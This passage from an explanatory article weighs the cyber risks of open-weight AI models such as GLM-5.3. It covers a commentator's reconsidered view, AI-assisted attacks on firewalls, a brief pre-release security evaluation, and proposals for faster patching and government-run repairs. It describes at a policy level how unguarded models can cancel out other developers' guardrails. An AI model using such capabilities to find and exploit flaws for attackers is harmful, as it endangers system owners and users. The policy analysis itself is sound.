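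Defenders can benefit from unguarded models too, as Hugging Face did when it used GLM-5.2 to analyse a break-in at the company. Its chief executive, Clem Delangue, argues that the systems that stop one attack can fend off millions more. But the slow installation of patches suggests that defences often spread more slowly than attacks, which makes his argument less convincing.

Nathan Lambert, who writes the newsletter Interconnects, doubts that the spread of these models is as dangerous as Anthropic and others warned in April. In *Was I wrong about open models & cyber risks?* (Lambert, 2026), he returns to an earlier claim that the world would have been "more or less fine" if someone had accidentally published Mythos's weights. He reasoned that GLM-5.3 had reached the same level and that little had visibly changed over a month after its release. He expected attacks to increase faster, but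 not to jump suddenly. An exploit is also only one part of an attack. With the Firefox exploit, for example, a criminal would still have to get victims to visit the web page.

The events of October made Lambert less confident. He still largely stands by his view, but he admits that he is nervous about it and isn't a cybersecurity expert, and he no longer thinks "fine" is the right word for a period of expensive, forced changes to software. The evidence from that month is mixed. Attackers took over 24 firewalls by combining PHP2Shell with another flaw, and attempts were widespread, but Hacktron reports that confirmed break-ins were much rarer. The rise in AI-assisted attacks that the NCSC reported began in September, just after GLM-5.3's release. That could be a coincidence, since attackers were already using the ARTEX framework in August, and ARTEX also works with closed models. We can't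 tell how much of the rise to blame on open weights without knowing which models attackers used.

### Common rules and faster patching

If one unguarded model is enough to undo the effect of everyone else's guardrails, developers could try to agree on common rules. Z.ai delayed the release of GLM-5.3's weights by two weeks and used the time to evaluate the model with vetted security partners. It then published the weights under a licence that lets almost anyone use them. This shows that a developer of open-weight models may be willing to delay a release, but a delay this short achieves little. Maintainers needed about two weeks, on average, to patch one serious flaw found by Mythos Preview, so users would have no time to install the patch before the weights were public.

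A rule that gave defenders several months with each new model before publication would help much more, but only if every company near the frontier followed it, including those in China. Ding and Anderson reported some movement in that direction in November, when Chinese AI firms were scaling back cyber capabilities amid a proposed export ban. Future models may so spread more slowly than AISI's estimate implies. But no rule can recall GLM-5.3, and making a model worse at hacking also makes it less able to find flaws for defenders to fix.

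Faster patching works whichever model an attacker uses. According to CyberScoop, the cybersecurity agencies of the Five Eyes countries (the United States, Britain, Canada, Australia and New Zealand) named slow patching, old systems and weak access controls among the weaknesses that AI will be best at exploiting. Anthropic said in June that it would gradually shift its support from finding vulnerabilities to getting fixes written and installed. Aguirre and colleagues also urge companies to keep patching known flaws and to expect more persistent attackers.

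But Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, called the process of fixing PHP slow and manual, and didn't think it could cope with the number of exploits to come. According to Mother Jones, he suggested that governments might have to monitor infrastructure across the internet and perhaps even repair other people's servers. Such repairs would reach users who never install updates, which guardrails can't do. But owners would have to trust a government with access to their machines, and a faulty repair could take down many machines at once.
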